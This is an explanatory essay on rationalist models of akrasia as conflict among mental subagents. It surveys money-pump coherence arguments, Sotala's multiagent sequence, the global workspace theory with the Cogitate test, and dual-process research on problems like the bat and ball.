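# Multiagent models of motivation and akrasia in rationalist writing

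## Akrasia, subagents and coherence: the background

Akrasia means acting against one's own judgment of what is best, and procrastination is the standard example. The word is Greek for a lack of self-control, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will*. Since about 2009, writers in the rationalist community have tried to explain akrasia by describing the mind as several parts that want different things. The community is a loose network of people interested in clear reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence, and it meets mainly on the website LessWrong.

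The early LessWrong post *Akrasia as a collective action problem* (2010) describes a familiar case. Maud sets her alarm for six because she thinks getting up then is the best plan, but when it rings she presses snooze repeatedly. Mass General Brigham's *Don’t hit snooze on new research about waking up each morning* reports on sleep-app data from more than 21,000 people, who pressed snooze on close to 56% of 3 million nights. Some of them surely planned to, since a person can set an early alarm in order to doze for twenty minutes, but Maud had planned to get up at six.

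The akratic person is puzzling because we normally explain what people do by their beliefs and goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) contrasts two people. Jimmy picks chocolate mousse over dry cereal although he thinks the cereal is healthier, which is unsurprising because he judged the mousse the better dessert overall. Joseph does one thing while convinced that another is better all things considered, and the usual explanation fails. The philosopher Donald Davidson defined such action as occurring when an agent acts intentionally, believes an alternative is open, and judges that alternative better, all things considered.

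By that definition, Maud is akratic only if, with her hand on the button, she still thinks she ought to be up. If she changed her mind when the alarm rang, she has a different problem. Rationalist writers tend to discuss the two problems together, but an explanation of one may not apply to the other.

A subagent is a part of a mind or system described as having its own goals or beliefs. People naturally talk this way when they say that one part of Maud wants to get up and another part wants to sleep. How much this implies depends on how literally one takes it. As a figure of speech, it means only that Maud has two conflicting desires. It implies nothing about the brain and explains no more than "I'm torn" does.

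A subagent can also be a set of beliefs and habits that a single system uses at some times and not at others. Kaj Sotala, who has written about subagents at length, allows for this more passive kind in a reference entry on the subject. In this sense, Maud at six, warm and half asleep, would not be using the reasons she had at eleven the night before, and a note beside the clock might be enough to bring them back. In a still more literal sense, a subagent can be a process that pursues its own goal and works against its rivals. The note might then do little, because a process whose goal is sleep could find some other way to keep her in bed.

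Sotala's own position lies between the last two. In *My current take on Internal Family Systems "parts"*, Sotala (2022) describes parts as clusters of beliefs, emotions and values that become active at different times. He considers them more than metaphorical but less literal than therapy books make them sound. One of his examples is a therapy client with a "confuser" part, which muddles her thinking whenever something unpleasant comes up. He suggests that she once felt uncomfortable and happened to become confused, the discomfort faded, and a learning system in her brain began to repeat the confusion. He does not suppose that a sentient being in her head wants her muddled. He adds that working with such a pattern goes better if one treats it as a person, but he bases this on his interpretation and cites no trial.

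### Coherence and the money pump

Decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, makes precise the picture of a person as one agent. Its basic notion is preference, a comparison of two options by how desirable they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out two conditions on preferences. Completeness requires that for any two options, the agent ranks one above the other or ranks them equal. Transitivity requires that if the agent considers B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then it considers C at least as good as A. A utility function assigns a number to each option so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher number. For any finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are coherent in the formal sense when a utility function can represent them.

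Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) shows how an ordinary coffee drinker could fall short of this. Cups A, B and C contain three, two and one lumps of sugar. She cannot taste the difference that one lump makes, and between cups that taste the same she prefers less sugar, so she prefers B to A and C to B. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she has a sweet tooth, so she prefers A to C.

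Suppose she holds A, and each of these preferences is worth a little more than $1 to her. She accepts a trader's offer of B for A plus $1, then pays $1 to swap B for C and another $1 to swap C for A. She now has the cup she started with and $3 less, and the trader can repeat the cycle, which is called a money pump. No utility function fits her preferences, because it would have to assign B a higher number than A, C a higher number than B, and A a higher number than C, which would make A's number higher than itself.

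An obvious objection is that she can avoid being exploited if she knows all three offers in advance. She knows that she would take the last one, so accepting the second swap would leave her with A and $3 down. Refusing it leaves her with B and $1 down, which she prefers, so she stops at B. Gustafsson grants this and rearranges the offers. The trader now begins by asking $1 to let her keep A and end the dealing. If she refuses, she may have C for free and stop there. If she refuses that too, she may swap A for B for free. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would take B over A at the last offer, and therefore C over B at the middle one. The opening offer is then a choice between C and A minus $1. She prefers A even at that price, so she pays $1 for a cup she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

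Maud's preferences may change overnight, whereas those of Gustafsson's drinker stay the same throughout. At eleven at night she might pay a neighbour $1 to knock at six, and at six pay another $1 to make the knocking stop. She would lose $2 and stay in bed, even though her preferences at each hour may be orderly on their own, which is one reason to model her as two agents.

Whether the stricter case, where Maud still judges at six that she should get up, counts as akrasia depends on what "preference" means. Revealed preference theory, which is popular among economists, equates preference with choice. On that view, Maud prefers to sleep in because that is what she does, so akrasia is impossible by definition. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead treat a preference as a judgment that explains choices, and akrasia is possible only on this second view.

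Dividing the mind into subagents makes coherence harder to explain. Sotala's *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019) starts from the fact that many ways of combining several agents' preferences don't produce a consistent ordering. Majority voting is the classic example. Suppose a mind has three parts: the first ranks C above B above A, the second B above A above C, and the third A above C above B. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three parts prefer B to A, two prefer C to B, and two prefer A to C. The mind as a whole therefore has cyclic preferences like the coffee drinker's, and the trader can use it as a money pump.

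Sotala asks why people generally don't get money-pumped. To explain this, he uses coherence in a looser sense, in which a coherent agent switches to a better strategy for reaching its goals once it becomes aware of one. For example, someone who does the daily chores in a wasteful order will usually change the order once a friend points it out. Sotala finds the same pattern in experiments where people answer the same question differently depending on its wording. The effect is weaker when the same people see both versions, because many of them notice the inconsistency and correct it.

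Someone can be coherent in one sense but not the other. The coffee drinker might fix her preferences as soon as somebody explained the trick, and she would then count as coherent in Sotala's sense even though her preferences began as a cycle. Maud knows the better strategy but does not switch to it. Most of the models of akrasia are meant to explain this looser failure.

### From two subagents to many

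The idea of a mind made of parts is older than LessWrong. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that intelligence arises from many small processes, each mindless by itself. Sotala quotes a passage in which Minsky, bored and sleepy over a problem, imagined a rival about to solve it, and his anger kept him working. In Minsky's terms, Work had used Anger to hold off Sleep. He thought we would wear out our bodies if Work could switch Sleep off directly, so evolution removed the direct connections and left us to influence ourselves by fantasies and bribes, which often fail.

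Wei Dai, a computer engineer, published an early model of this kind, *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, on LessWrong in December 2009. He meant it as a test for anyone proposing to extract a person's preferences and put them into a rational form. His toy agent has two subagents. The master, which represents the unconscious, wants health, sex, status and power. It cannot act, but it can give the slave pleasure or pain and can change what the slave values. The slave, which represents the conscious mind, controls behaviour and does not know that the master exists. A slave devoted to number theory may suddenly become convinced that mathematics is a waste of time and politics is what matters, because the master has found a better route to status.

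Wei Dai asked whether one should extract the preferences of such an agent as a whole, those of the slave, or some compromise. He raised objections to each option and left the question open. One commenter objected to the mechanism, arguing that torture would be painless if the master could withhold pain whenever it was useless. Wei Dai said that the model ignored akrasia.

The psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander (2010) tried to fill that gap in *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents*. He divided the mind into U, the unconscious part, which controls behaviour, and C, the conscious part, which is something like a public relations office. C sincerely believes in admirable goals and does the talking, so nobody can catch the person in a lie. But if U ignored C completely, other people, and eventually C, would notice the hypocrisy. U therefore lets C's principles govern behaviour when the gain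 in reputation, or in C's belief in its own sincerity, outweighs what U gives up. The rest of the time, U does not let them govern, and the person experiences akrasia.

Alexander's best illustration is the time he crossed the street to avoid a beggar. Someone who wanted to give would walk up to the man, and someone who didn't could walk past him. Crossing the street makes sense if U is trying to keep both the money and C's good opinion of itself.

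Commenters quickly pointed out that a theorist who can give U and C whatever motives are convenient can fit almost any behaviour. One of them did derive a prediction, that people should suffer less akrasia when their reputation depends on reaching a goal and not just on being seen to work at it, but could not tell from personal experience whether it held. Another admitted to akrasia but denied that it showed anything more than being "sometimes conflicted". Alexander himself claimed to explain only one kind of akrasia. He thought another came from hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overweight rewards that are close at hand. Maud's akrasia looks more like this second kind, since nobody is watching her at six in the morning.

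*Akrasia as a collective action problem* instead divides Maud into selves at different times of day. MorningMaud bears all the discomfort of getting up, while the later Mauds share the benefits. If she stays in bed, she is like a factory that keeps its profits while its neighbours breathe the smoke. The remedies also come from politics and economics. Maud can legislate, by exerting willpower; negotiate, by promising herself a hot shower or one late morning a week; or deputize a friend to hold her to the plan.

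The bargain over the shower tempts MorningMaud only if she cares about the Maud who will be in the shower ten minutes later, but the model starts by assuming that the Mauds care little for one another. A commenter objected more broadly that nothing in the brain is anything like a miniature person one could negotiate with, and recommended an alarm clock that rolls away on wheels.

These posts treated inner conflict as one topic among many, but Sotala wanted it nearer the centre. His *Sequence introduction* (2019) calls the idea that a person is an agent with beliefs and goals a leaky abstraction, a programmer's term for a simplification that works until a detail it hides causes trouble. He thought the biggest flaw of the original Sequences, the essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky on which LessWrong was founded, was that they ignored this problem. Anyone who assumes that people are goal-directed agents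 will look for the source of irrationality in cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgment), since an agent with clear goals can hardly go wrong in any other way. Sotala wrote that, in retrospect, learning about biases does not seem to make people much more effective.

He gave no data for that last claim. The first half of the complaint is stronger. Maud's case supports it because she can press the button without being wrong about anything, so correcting her beliefs would not get her out of bed. Bloom, Sotala and Nesov describe the practical side of the disagreement in a community reference entry on akrasia. They write that some people recommend more willpower, while many others prefer to work on the conflict itself until they want to do the task.

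Much of Sotala's vocabulary comes from Internal Family Systems (IFS), a psychotherapy developed by Richard Schwartz that treats the mind as a set of parts. Some parts hold painful memories, and others, called protectors, keep those memories from surfacing. In *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* (2019), Sotala recalls twice reading about IFS and dismissing it as nonsense. He changed his mind after practising a related technique on emotional problems and running into things that IFS turned out to have predicted. He also warns that there is conspicuously little peer-reviewed evidence for IFS, and that his own parts felt less like characters than like bodily sensations and "shards of desire".

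*Multiagent Models of Mind* grew to 22 posts. The Foundational Research Institute, a group concerned with reducing future suffering, initially supported the writing. The sequence aimed to replace the single agent with a more detailed model drawn from neuroscience, psychotherapy and meditation, and to explain when a collection of subagents changes its behaviour for the better and when it gets stuck. Sotala's short answer for why it gets stuck is that akrasia is disagreement among subagents about what to do. To explain more than Maud's "part of me wants to sleep" does, this account needs a physical means for the parts to influence one another. Sotala looked for it in the global workspace, a proposed brain-wide system that broadcasts one selected content at a time to many specialised processes.

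## Global workspace theory as the scientific basis

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the late 1980s to explain what consciousness adds to the large amount of work the brain does without it. In his account, the brain contains many specialised processors that run at once, doing jobs such as recognising faces or keeping track of one's location. At any moment, one coalition of processors gets its output into a workspace of very limited capacity, which broadcasts that output to all the others. In this theory, being conscious of something means having it broadcast this way.

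The French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene has worked on a neuronal version of the theory since 1998. In *Bref historique des recherches sur la conscience*, Dehaene (2026) asks what makes a driver aware of the fuel light when the car is not. A circuit in the car detects that the tank is low, but the rest of the car runs as before. A driver who notices the light can mention it, remember where the last petrol station was, or work out whether the fuel will last.

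"Conscious" here refers only to conscious access, meaning that something has entered a person's awareness and she can report it. The philosopher Ned Block and the neuroscientist Victor Lamme suggest that experience can occur without such access. Sotala's model does not depend on whether they are right, because it relies only on a claim about how information travels.

In the version Dehaene developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache, the visual areas automatically process a word flashed on a screen and pass the signal forward, while other processors deal with sounds, posture and everything else. The signals compete, and the outcome depends on stimulus strength and attention. A weak signal dies out. A strong signal that gets no attention stays active in its own processors and may get through later. A strong signal that gets attention reaches neurons whose long fibres link distant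 regions, especially in the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain. These neurons excite one another and send signals back to the visual areas, which strengthens the original signal further.

Dehaene calls this sudden, self-sustaining activity ignition. *Book Summary* (Sotala, 2019), an account of Dehaene's *Consciousness and the Brain* (2014), compares it to applause that starts with one person, spreads to a few others and soon fills the hall. Ignition lasts at least one or two tenths of a second. During that time, the word is available throughout the brain, and other contents have to wait.

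The wiring of the cortex suits such a system. Tracer studies in macaques found direct connections between about 66% of all pairs of cortical areas, but between 92% of pairs within a core of frontal, parietal and temporal areas. The theory also makes the distinctive prediction that awareness should switch on abruptly. In a computer simulation that Dehaene, Claire Sergent and Changeux published in 2003, early activity rose smoothly with the strength of the stimulus, but the later stage either ignited or failed to.

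### Masking, arithmetic and the attentional blink

Masking experiments test that prediction. The experimenter flashes a word between masks (meaningless shapes) and varies how long the word stays up. Nobody sees the word at about 40 milliseconds, but at about 50, depending on the person, people see it half the time. They report seeing either the whole word or none of it, rather than a little more of it as the time increases.

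Dehaene also flashed words for 43 milliseconds and recorded brain activity. When people didn't see the word, the first visual area responded clearly, but the activity weakened as it moved forward. When they saw it, the activity grew as it moved forward and spread to the parietal and prefrontal lobes. The flash lasted the same time in both cases, so the difference must have arisen in the brain.

The brain can process words and chess positions that people don't consciously see. People classify a visible "RANGE" faster after an invisible "range", but not after an invisible "anger", which has the same letters. Chess masters recognise a check faster if an invisible position flashed beforehand was also a check.

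Unconscious processing seems unable to use the result of one step as the input to the next. In one experiment, people saw a masked digit and had to name it, add two to it, or say whether it was smaller than five. According to *Book Summary*, people who had to guess were right about half the time on all three tasks. That is good for naming a digit, but it is no better than chance for a question with only two answers, so the figure can hardly show success on the third task. When people had to add two and then compare the result with five, they did no better than chance. Dehaene concludes that chaining operations requires consciousness. The result is somewhat less decisive than it sounds, because two unreliable steps in a row produce more errors than either step alone.

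The attentional blink shows the workspace's other limit, that it handles one thing at a time. People watch a rapid stream of symbols, mostly digits, and try to remember the few letters among them. They easily remember the first letter, but if a second follows quickly, they often miss it and may be surprised to learn it was there. A stimulus needs at least a third of a second to reach the workspace. According to Dehaene, the first letter still occupies the workspace when the second arrives, and the second letter's signal fades before there is room for it.

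Sotala questioned how far to trust these results, because Dehaene wrote the book before psychologists had fully recognised how many of their findings fail to replicate. He noted that a large replication project in 2015 had reproduced 50% of recent results in cognitive psychology, against 25% in social psychology, and he expected the book to be broadly right. He also pointed out that a reader who distrusts brain imaging can ignore it and keep the behavioural results. This matters for his own model, which rests mostly on behaviour.

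The frontal activity in the imaging might come from preparing a report, since people who see the word also have to say so. A 2014 study of binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different image and perception alternates between them, found much less frontal activity when eye movements replaced spoken or manual reports. Dehaene (2026), in *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, answers with more sensitive recordings from monkeys, whose prefrontal neurons signalled which image the animal perceived even when it did not have to report it. He also cites 15 patients with damage to the left prefrontal cortex, who had more trouble than healthy people seeing masked digits. When patients and healthy people gave the same answer about whether they had seen a digit, they named it equally well. The damage had apparently impaired conscious access but not unconscious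 processing.

### Subagents as rules

Sotala's model uses this theory to describe how a mind runs. He borrows Dehaene's comparison of conscious thought to a production system, a design from artificial intelligence. A production system has a working memory that holds a few items, and a set of rules of the form "if this appears, do that". When several rules match, the system selects one by some criterion. That rule changes the memory's contents, and the cycle repeats. In Sotala's version, the workspace is the memory and the subagents supply the rules. Each subagent reads what the workspace broadcasts, and when the content matches one of its rules, it competes to put something new there. *Sequence introduction* describes such a system as equivalent to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer.

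Sotala uses the example of someone multiplying 12 by 13 in her head. The problem enters the workspace and every subagent receives it. Most have no rule that applies. One has a rule for splitting up awkward multiplications, and it replaces the problem with 12 times 10, to be followed by 12 times 3. The first part calls up 120, which is held in memory while the second part occupies the workspace and calls up 36. The 120 then returns from memory, and a rule for addition turns "120 plus 36" into 156. No subagent needed a rule for the whole calculation. The "single object" in the workspace evidently has to include compounds such as "120 plus 36", because the addition rule needs both numbers at once.

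The rules work together in arithmetic, but they can conflict when several respond to the same event. When Maud's alarm rings at six, one rule may bring up last night's plan and another the warmth of the bed. If the warmth wins, every subagent receives it, and it can trigger a rule that connects warmth with the snooze button. The plan can return only by displacing the warmth. Sotala's account of akrasia explains such contests by the strength of each subagent's bid, a signal supporting an action.

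Some of Maud's actions can bypass this cycle. In an early simulation by Dehaene, Michel Kerszberg and Changeux, workspace neurons were active while the network worked out an unfamiliar task, and their activity faded as the task became routine. After enough mornings, Maud might press the button before any thought about it reached the workspace. That would be a bad habit, but by Davidson's definition it would be akrasia only if she pressed the button intentionally.

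### The Cogitate test

In 2025 the theory faced its most demanding test so far. The Cogitate Consortium brought together supporters of workspace theory, supporters of its rival, integrated information theory, and researchers committed to neither. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's capacity to influence itself, and its supporters locate this network mainly at the back of the cortex. The two camps agreed in advance on predictions and on what would count as failure, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

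In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) studied 256 participants. They used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, on 120 of them and magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, on 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Participants saw faces, objects, letters and invented letter-like shapes, each clearly visible for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for a few specified targets. Most of the analysis used images that were not targets and required no response, which reduced interference from brain activity caused by reporting.

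Workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex would carry information about what people saw, and it did for broad categories. A computer program using signals from electrodes there could tell faces from objects about 70% of the time, for a few tenths of a second. With signals from electrodes at the back of the brain, it was more than 95% accurate for roughly as long as the picture stayed up. But the prefrontal electrodes gave no information about which way a face was turned or which particular face or object was shown, although people could plainly see both.

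The theory did worse on timing. It predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, because both events change what a person is conscious of. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when the picture appeared, but in the planned analysis none showed the predicted pair of bursts. A looser search found one electrode that did, but its responses came too early. The same analysis found the pattern in ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain, so the method could detect it.

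The third set of predictions concerned connections between brain regions. The measure that both sides had agreed on supported neither theory. Using a measure they added later, the researchers found brief links between prefrontal and visual areas, as workspace theory predicts. They did not find the lasting synchrony at the back of the cortex that integrated information theory requires. This was that theory's most serious failure, although only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered most for the test.

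Defenders of workspace theory replied that the study had confirmed the theory's main claim. *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’* argues that clearly visible pictures set off activity across the brain even when they were irrelevant to the task. It adds that every picture was visible, so the experiment could not compare conscious with unconscious processing, which is where the theory makes its central predictions. Ferrante and colleagues had defended this choice by arguing that with strong, attended pictures nobody could blame a missing effect on a weak signal. Both points are fair, because the experiment could show that a predicted pattern was absent but not which of the activity it found was related to consciousness.

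Dehaene has a more specific explanation for the missing second burst. The advance protocol had predicted one only if people consciously noticed the picture disappear, and the task gave them no reason to. He suspects they took in each picture briefly and then thought about something else. He thinks the recordings were too coarse to show the missing details, since each electrode pools the activity of many thousands of neurons.

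In 2026 Alex Lepauvre, Dehaene and two colleagues tested the first of these explanations with the same kind of pictures. They gave people a second task, which was to make a decision about a sound, and measured how much the pictures slowed that decision. If a picture occupies the workspace, it should delay the decision. A picture's appearance caused a large delay, even when people didn't have to respond to the picture. Its disappearance had a very small effect, which Dehaene thinks may have come from people's expectations.

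This makes the missing burst much less damaging, but it also implies that someone who looks at a face for a second and a half may be conscious of it for only a fraction of that time. Dehaene accepts this and calls the opposite view naive. A critic can reply that the experiment measured when central processing was busy, which only someone who already accepts the theory would equate with consciousness. Even if the critic is right, the delay is good evidence for what Sotala's model needs, which is a central stage that deals with one thing at a time.

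The larger dispute remains open. In February 2026 the consortium had not yet published its second experiment, which compares pictures people notice with pictures they miss. That month, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) described plans to test both theories in monkeys and mice.

### From processors to agents

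None of this evidence requires the specialised processes to have goals. *Sequence introduction* calls workspace theory "a component of a multiagent model", covering how agents exchange information. That description is reasonable if we already assume the agents exist, but Baars and Dehaene describe only processors, and a processor that recognises faces has no preference about what the person does next. In *Book Summary*, Sotala openly presents the step from processors to agents as a supposition, writing that if we regard the brain's systems as subagents, we can restate the findings in those terms. The restatement is legitimate, but it adds no evidence that the systems have goals.

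To count as an agent with a goal, a process must favour some outcomes over others, and how strongly it competes to enter the workspace must depend on those outcomes, not just on how loud or bright the stimulus is. To be a subagent in the most literal sense, it must also have other methods to try if one fails, which a rule like "if sleepy, press snooze" lacks.

Some of the experiments that Dehaene's book describes do support the first requirement. In one, people won or lost money by choosing whether to press a button. Before each choice, a shape they couldn't consciously see indicated the right answer, and they came to choose correctly 63% of the time. In another experiment, people drew cards from good and bad decks. Their hands began to sweat when they were about to draw from a bad deck, well before they could say which decks were bad. So unconscious processes can learn what is worth doing.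 But one system of values, serving one set of goals, could have produced both results.

Conflict needs at least two sources of motivation, so Sotala goes beyond Dehaene's book and draws on another theory, PRISM, in which consciousness serves to settle conflicting plans for the muscles. For example, a person carrying a hot cup of tea wants to drop it but also wants to get it to the table, and the two urges probably come from quite different systems. PRISM is an addition to workspace theory, and it is much closer to what a theory of akrasia needs.

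The workspace might explain some of Maud's trouble without subagents. Even with a single set of goals, she can think of only one thing at a time, so the warmth of the bed may keep her from thinking of her reasons for getting up. This explanation fails in the strict case, where Maud is thinking that she ought to get up as she presses the button. Something other than that thought is moving her hand, which could be a subagent with its own goal or a habit. Workspace theory gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

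Most of the ways Dehaene could be wrong about ignition would not undermine Sotala's model. Its account of Maud does not depend on whether the broadcast comes from the front or the back of the brain, or whether a second burst occurs when a picture disappears. If the prefrontal cortex broadcasts only broad categories, as the Cogitate results might suggest, subagents would receive summaries, which fits Dehaene's comparison of the contents of consciousness to the short briefing a president gets from the FBI. The model takes from the theory the bottleneck and the sharing of what passes through it. Behavioural evidence also supports the bottleneck. *Answering questions about consciousness by modeling perception as covert behavior* notes that simulations of a limited central "routing" resource account well for the attentional blink and for delays between tasks.

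It would matter more if ignition were a matter of degree, because several contents could then be half-broadcast at once, and the contest between Maud's plan and her warm bed might end in a blend of the two. The model would have a serious problem if the brain's systems mostly exchanged information privately, in pairs. Sotala allows for other channels, since the index to *Multiagent Models of Mind* describes the subsystems as communicating only "in part" through the workspace. But if little of the information passed through the workspace, becoming aware of a conflict would not necessarily give the conflicting subagents any new information, and Sotala would need another explanation of why awareness should help to resolve it.

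## Two systems or many subagents

The best-known division of the mind has two parts. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman contrasted System 1, which is quick and effortless, with System 2, which is slow and takes effort. System 1 handles 2 + 2, while System 2 works out 17 × 24. If these two systems were enough to explain inner conflict, akrasia would be System 2's failure to control System 1, and Sotala's many subagents would be unnecessary.

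Such views are generally called dual-process theories, and they grew out of research on reasoning in the 1970s and 1980s. Keith Stanovich introduced the labels "System 1" and "System 2" in 1999 for what a dozen or so of these theories had in common. Jonathan Evans's *In two minds* described a bold version in which System 1 is ancient and shared with other animals, while System 2 is recent and distinctively human.

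Evans and Stanovich later gave up the labels "System 1" and "System 2". In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013), they object that "System 1" sounds like one system when it covers a great many, including habits and practised skills. They prefer to speak of Type 1 and Type 2 processing, which leaves open how many systems do each kind. Kahneman was also cautious, calling his two systems "fictitious characters", as *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) points out.

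Evans and Stanovich define Type 2 processing as requiring working memory and involving cognitive decoupling, which means imagining something without confusing it with reality. For example, someone who sees an apple in a tree can imagine knocking it down with a stone while still believing it is on its branch. Type 1 processing runs automatically once triggered and does not need working memory. Other contrasts, such as fast against slow or unconscious against conscious, often accompany the two types but do not define them. Evans and Stanovich also reject the popular idea that Type 1 processing causes errors and Type 2 processing corrects them, because people can reason carefully from a bad rule and practised intuitions are often right.

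### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, because *x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10 gives *x* = 0.05, where *x* is the ball's price in dollars. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

Evans, Stanovich and Kahneman all hold that Type 1 processing supplies a default answer and Type 2 processing may or may not intervene. On this view, "10 cents" comes to mind at once, and most people accept it because checking takes effort. A few hold the answer back, work through the problem and replace it.

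In *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* (2019), Sotala argues instead that the Type 2 processing people use to work through a problem consists largely of Type 1 processes, with working memory chaining their outputs together. He tests the idea on ten of Kahneman's examples of System 2. When someone counts the letter *a* on a page, for instance, a fast process recognises each *a* and a rule adds one to a number held in memory. Some components, such as the memory store, serve only Type 2 processing, but they cannot work without fast processes to supply and transform their contents.

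Sotala's account extends easily to the bat-and-ball problem, though he does not work through it this way. The two amounts in the problem trigger a subtraction, and "10 cents" enters working memory. If nothing else is triggered, the person gives that answer. If a habit of checking is triggered, the 10 cents stays in memory as a supposition while one fast process adds a dollar to get the price of the bat and another adds the prices of the bat and ball. The total is $1.20, and comparing it with $1.10 exposes the mistake. Each step is about as easy as the subtraction that caused the error.

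On this account, people correct an intuition only if they recognise that the situation calls for it, know a better procedure, and have learned to use it in such situations. They don't have a second, wiser reasoner to call on. Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick's 2023 paper on the bat-and-ball problem, which covers 59 studies and more than 73,000 people, fits this account well. According to Nick Byrd's summary, *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, almost half of the online participants kept the answer "10 cents" even after the experimenters told them it was wrong. If they had merely been unwilling to make an effort, the warning should have helped more. But the result doesn't refute Stanovich, because he also recognises that people may lack the knowledge they need to reason well.

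Sotala's main evidence that the steps are automatic is that they feel automatic to him. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) reaches a similar view by treating all thinking as pattern completion, in which each thought calls up whatever usually follows it. The answer "10 cents" comes from a short chain of completions and "5 cents" from a longer one.

Evans and Stanovich's experimental evidence for two types comes partly from tasks that set belief against logic. In one set of experiments, people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 10% of invalid arguments with unbelievable ones. When people have to hurry or keep something else in mind, they rely more on belief and less on logic. Evans and Stanovich point out that if the pressure had only made the task harder, people would have started guessing instead. The shift towards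 belief is good evidence that judging the logic requires a resource that judging by belief does not. But it doesn't favour their theory over Sotala's, because a busy working memory would also disrupt a long chain of fast processes and leave a short one intact.

### Do the features go together?

The psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh attacked the whole typology in 2018. They argued that nobody had shown that the features of each type occur together, and they gave examples of processes that mix them. A skilled typist does not consciously monitor each keystroke but never starts typing without intending to. Thinking of the answer "10 cents" is also a mixture, because people can't stop it from coming to mind, yet it comes only if they intend to solve the problem.

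Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues (2018), a group that included Evans and Stanovich, replied that dual-process theory needs only one real dichotomy, not a matching list of features. Evans and Stanovich had already complained that earlier critics attacked a straw man by taking six pairs of features, which can combine in 64 ways, and assuming that the theory allowed only two of the combinations.

Melnikoff and Bargh answered in *The Insidious Number Two* that if a defining feature correlates with no other features, it predicts nothing. They also quoted their opponents' papers, which still described Type 1 processing as fast and Type 2 as slow. The quotations are embarrassing, but the argument goes too far. If Type 2 processing needs working memory, people whose working memory is busy should fail to reach the answers that depend on Type 2 processing. To make this a real prediction, the theory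 has to specify which answers those are. Dual-process theorists traditionally included the correct answers to problems like the bat and ball.

### Correct answers that come first

Wim De Neys and colleagues have tested that claim by asking people to answer each problem twice. People first answer against a deadline while holding something in memory, which leaves little room for deliberation. Then they see the problem again and take as long as they like. If correct answers come from deliberate correction, people who finish with "5 cents" should usually have started with "10 cents".

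Bago and De Neys (2017) found in four experiments on reasoning problems that people who ended up right had often been right the first time. Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Smart System 1*, reported seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem that also count against the view that people reach correct answers by correcting a wrong intuition. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, describes the same pattern in moral dilemmas and in decisions about sharing money. He also cites a large study of classic reasoning problems in which time pressure and similar constraints reduced average accuracy from 62% to 52%, so deliberation helped, but people could give most of the correct answers without it.

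These results concern only how people who answered correctly reached their answers. Correct final answers are fairly rare in such experiments, so the results do not mean that most people find the bat and ball easy. De Neys also grants that no deadline can completely rule out deliberation. Meyer and Frederick remain unconvinced that most correct answers are intuitive. Byrd asked people to think aloud and found rates of correct but unreflective answers from about 20% to 80% across his tests, with the higher rates on the bat and ball.

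Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) extended the pattern with the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", which most people answer with "two", forgetting that it was Noah. Their three experiments challenge the view that avoiding the mistake requires deliberate correction. *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm* (2025) likewise concludes that Type 1 processing can be sensitive to the logical structure of a problem. But a fast correct answer need not involve logic. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* (2025) considers whether people are responding to simpler cues that happen to suggest the same answer.

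No one has shown that deliberation does nothing, either. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (2026) found that time pressure substantially harmed the play of even elite chess players. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, a collaboration between researchers who had disagreed, Meyer, Attali, Kahneman and colleagues compared eight problems that had tempting wrong answers with eight mathematics problems of similar difficulty. The first set predicted other outcomes better because it measured reflection.

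De Neys has a further argument, about how people know when to deliberate. Suppose that only deliberation can produce the correct answer. To notice that an intuition conflicts with that answer, a person would already have to have deliberated. De Neys concludes that fast processing must make the decision to deliberate, and that it does so when intuitions conflict. He measures the uncertainty between two intuitions of strength *I*₁ and *I*₂ as

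*U* = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|,

where each strength lies between 0 and 1. If "10 cents" has strength 0.8 and "5 cents" 0.3, *U* is 0.5. If their strengths are 0.6 and 0.5, *U* is 0.9. Deliberation starts when *U* passes a threshold and stops when it falls back below. While it lasts, it can strengthen or weaken either intuition, or produce a new one.

The argument shows that some fast process must start deliberation, but not that fast processing must already have produced the correct answer. In De Neys's own model, a single weak intuition also creates high uncertainty, so a person could feel unsure about "10 cents" without any inkling of "5 cents".

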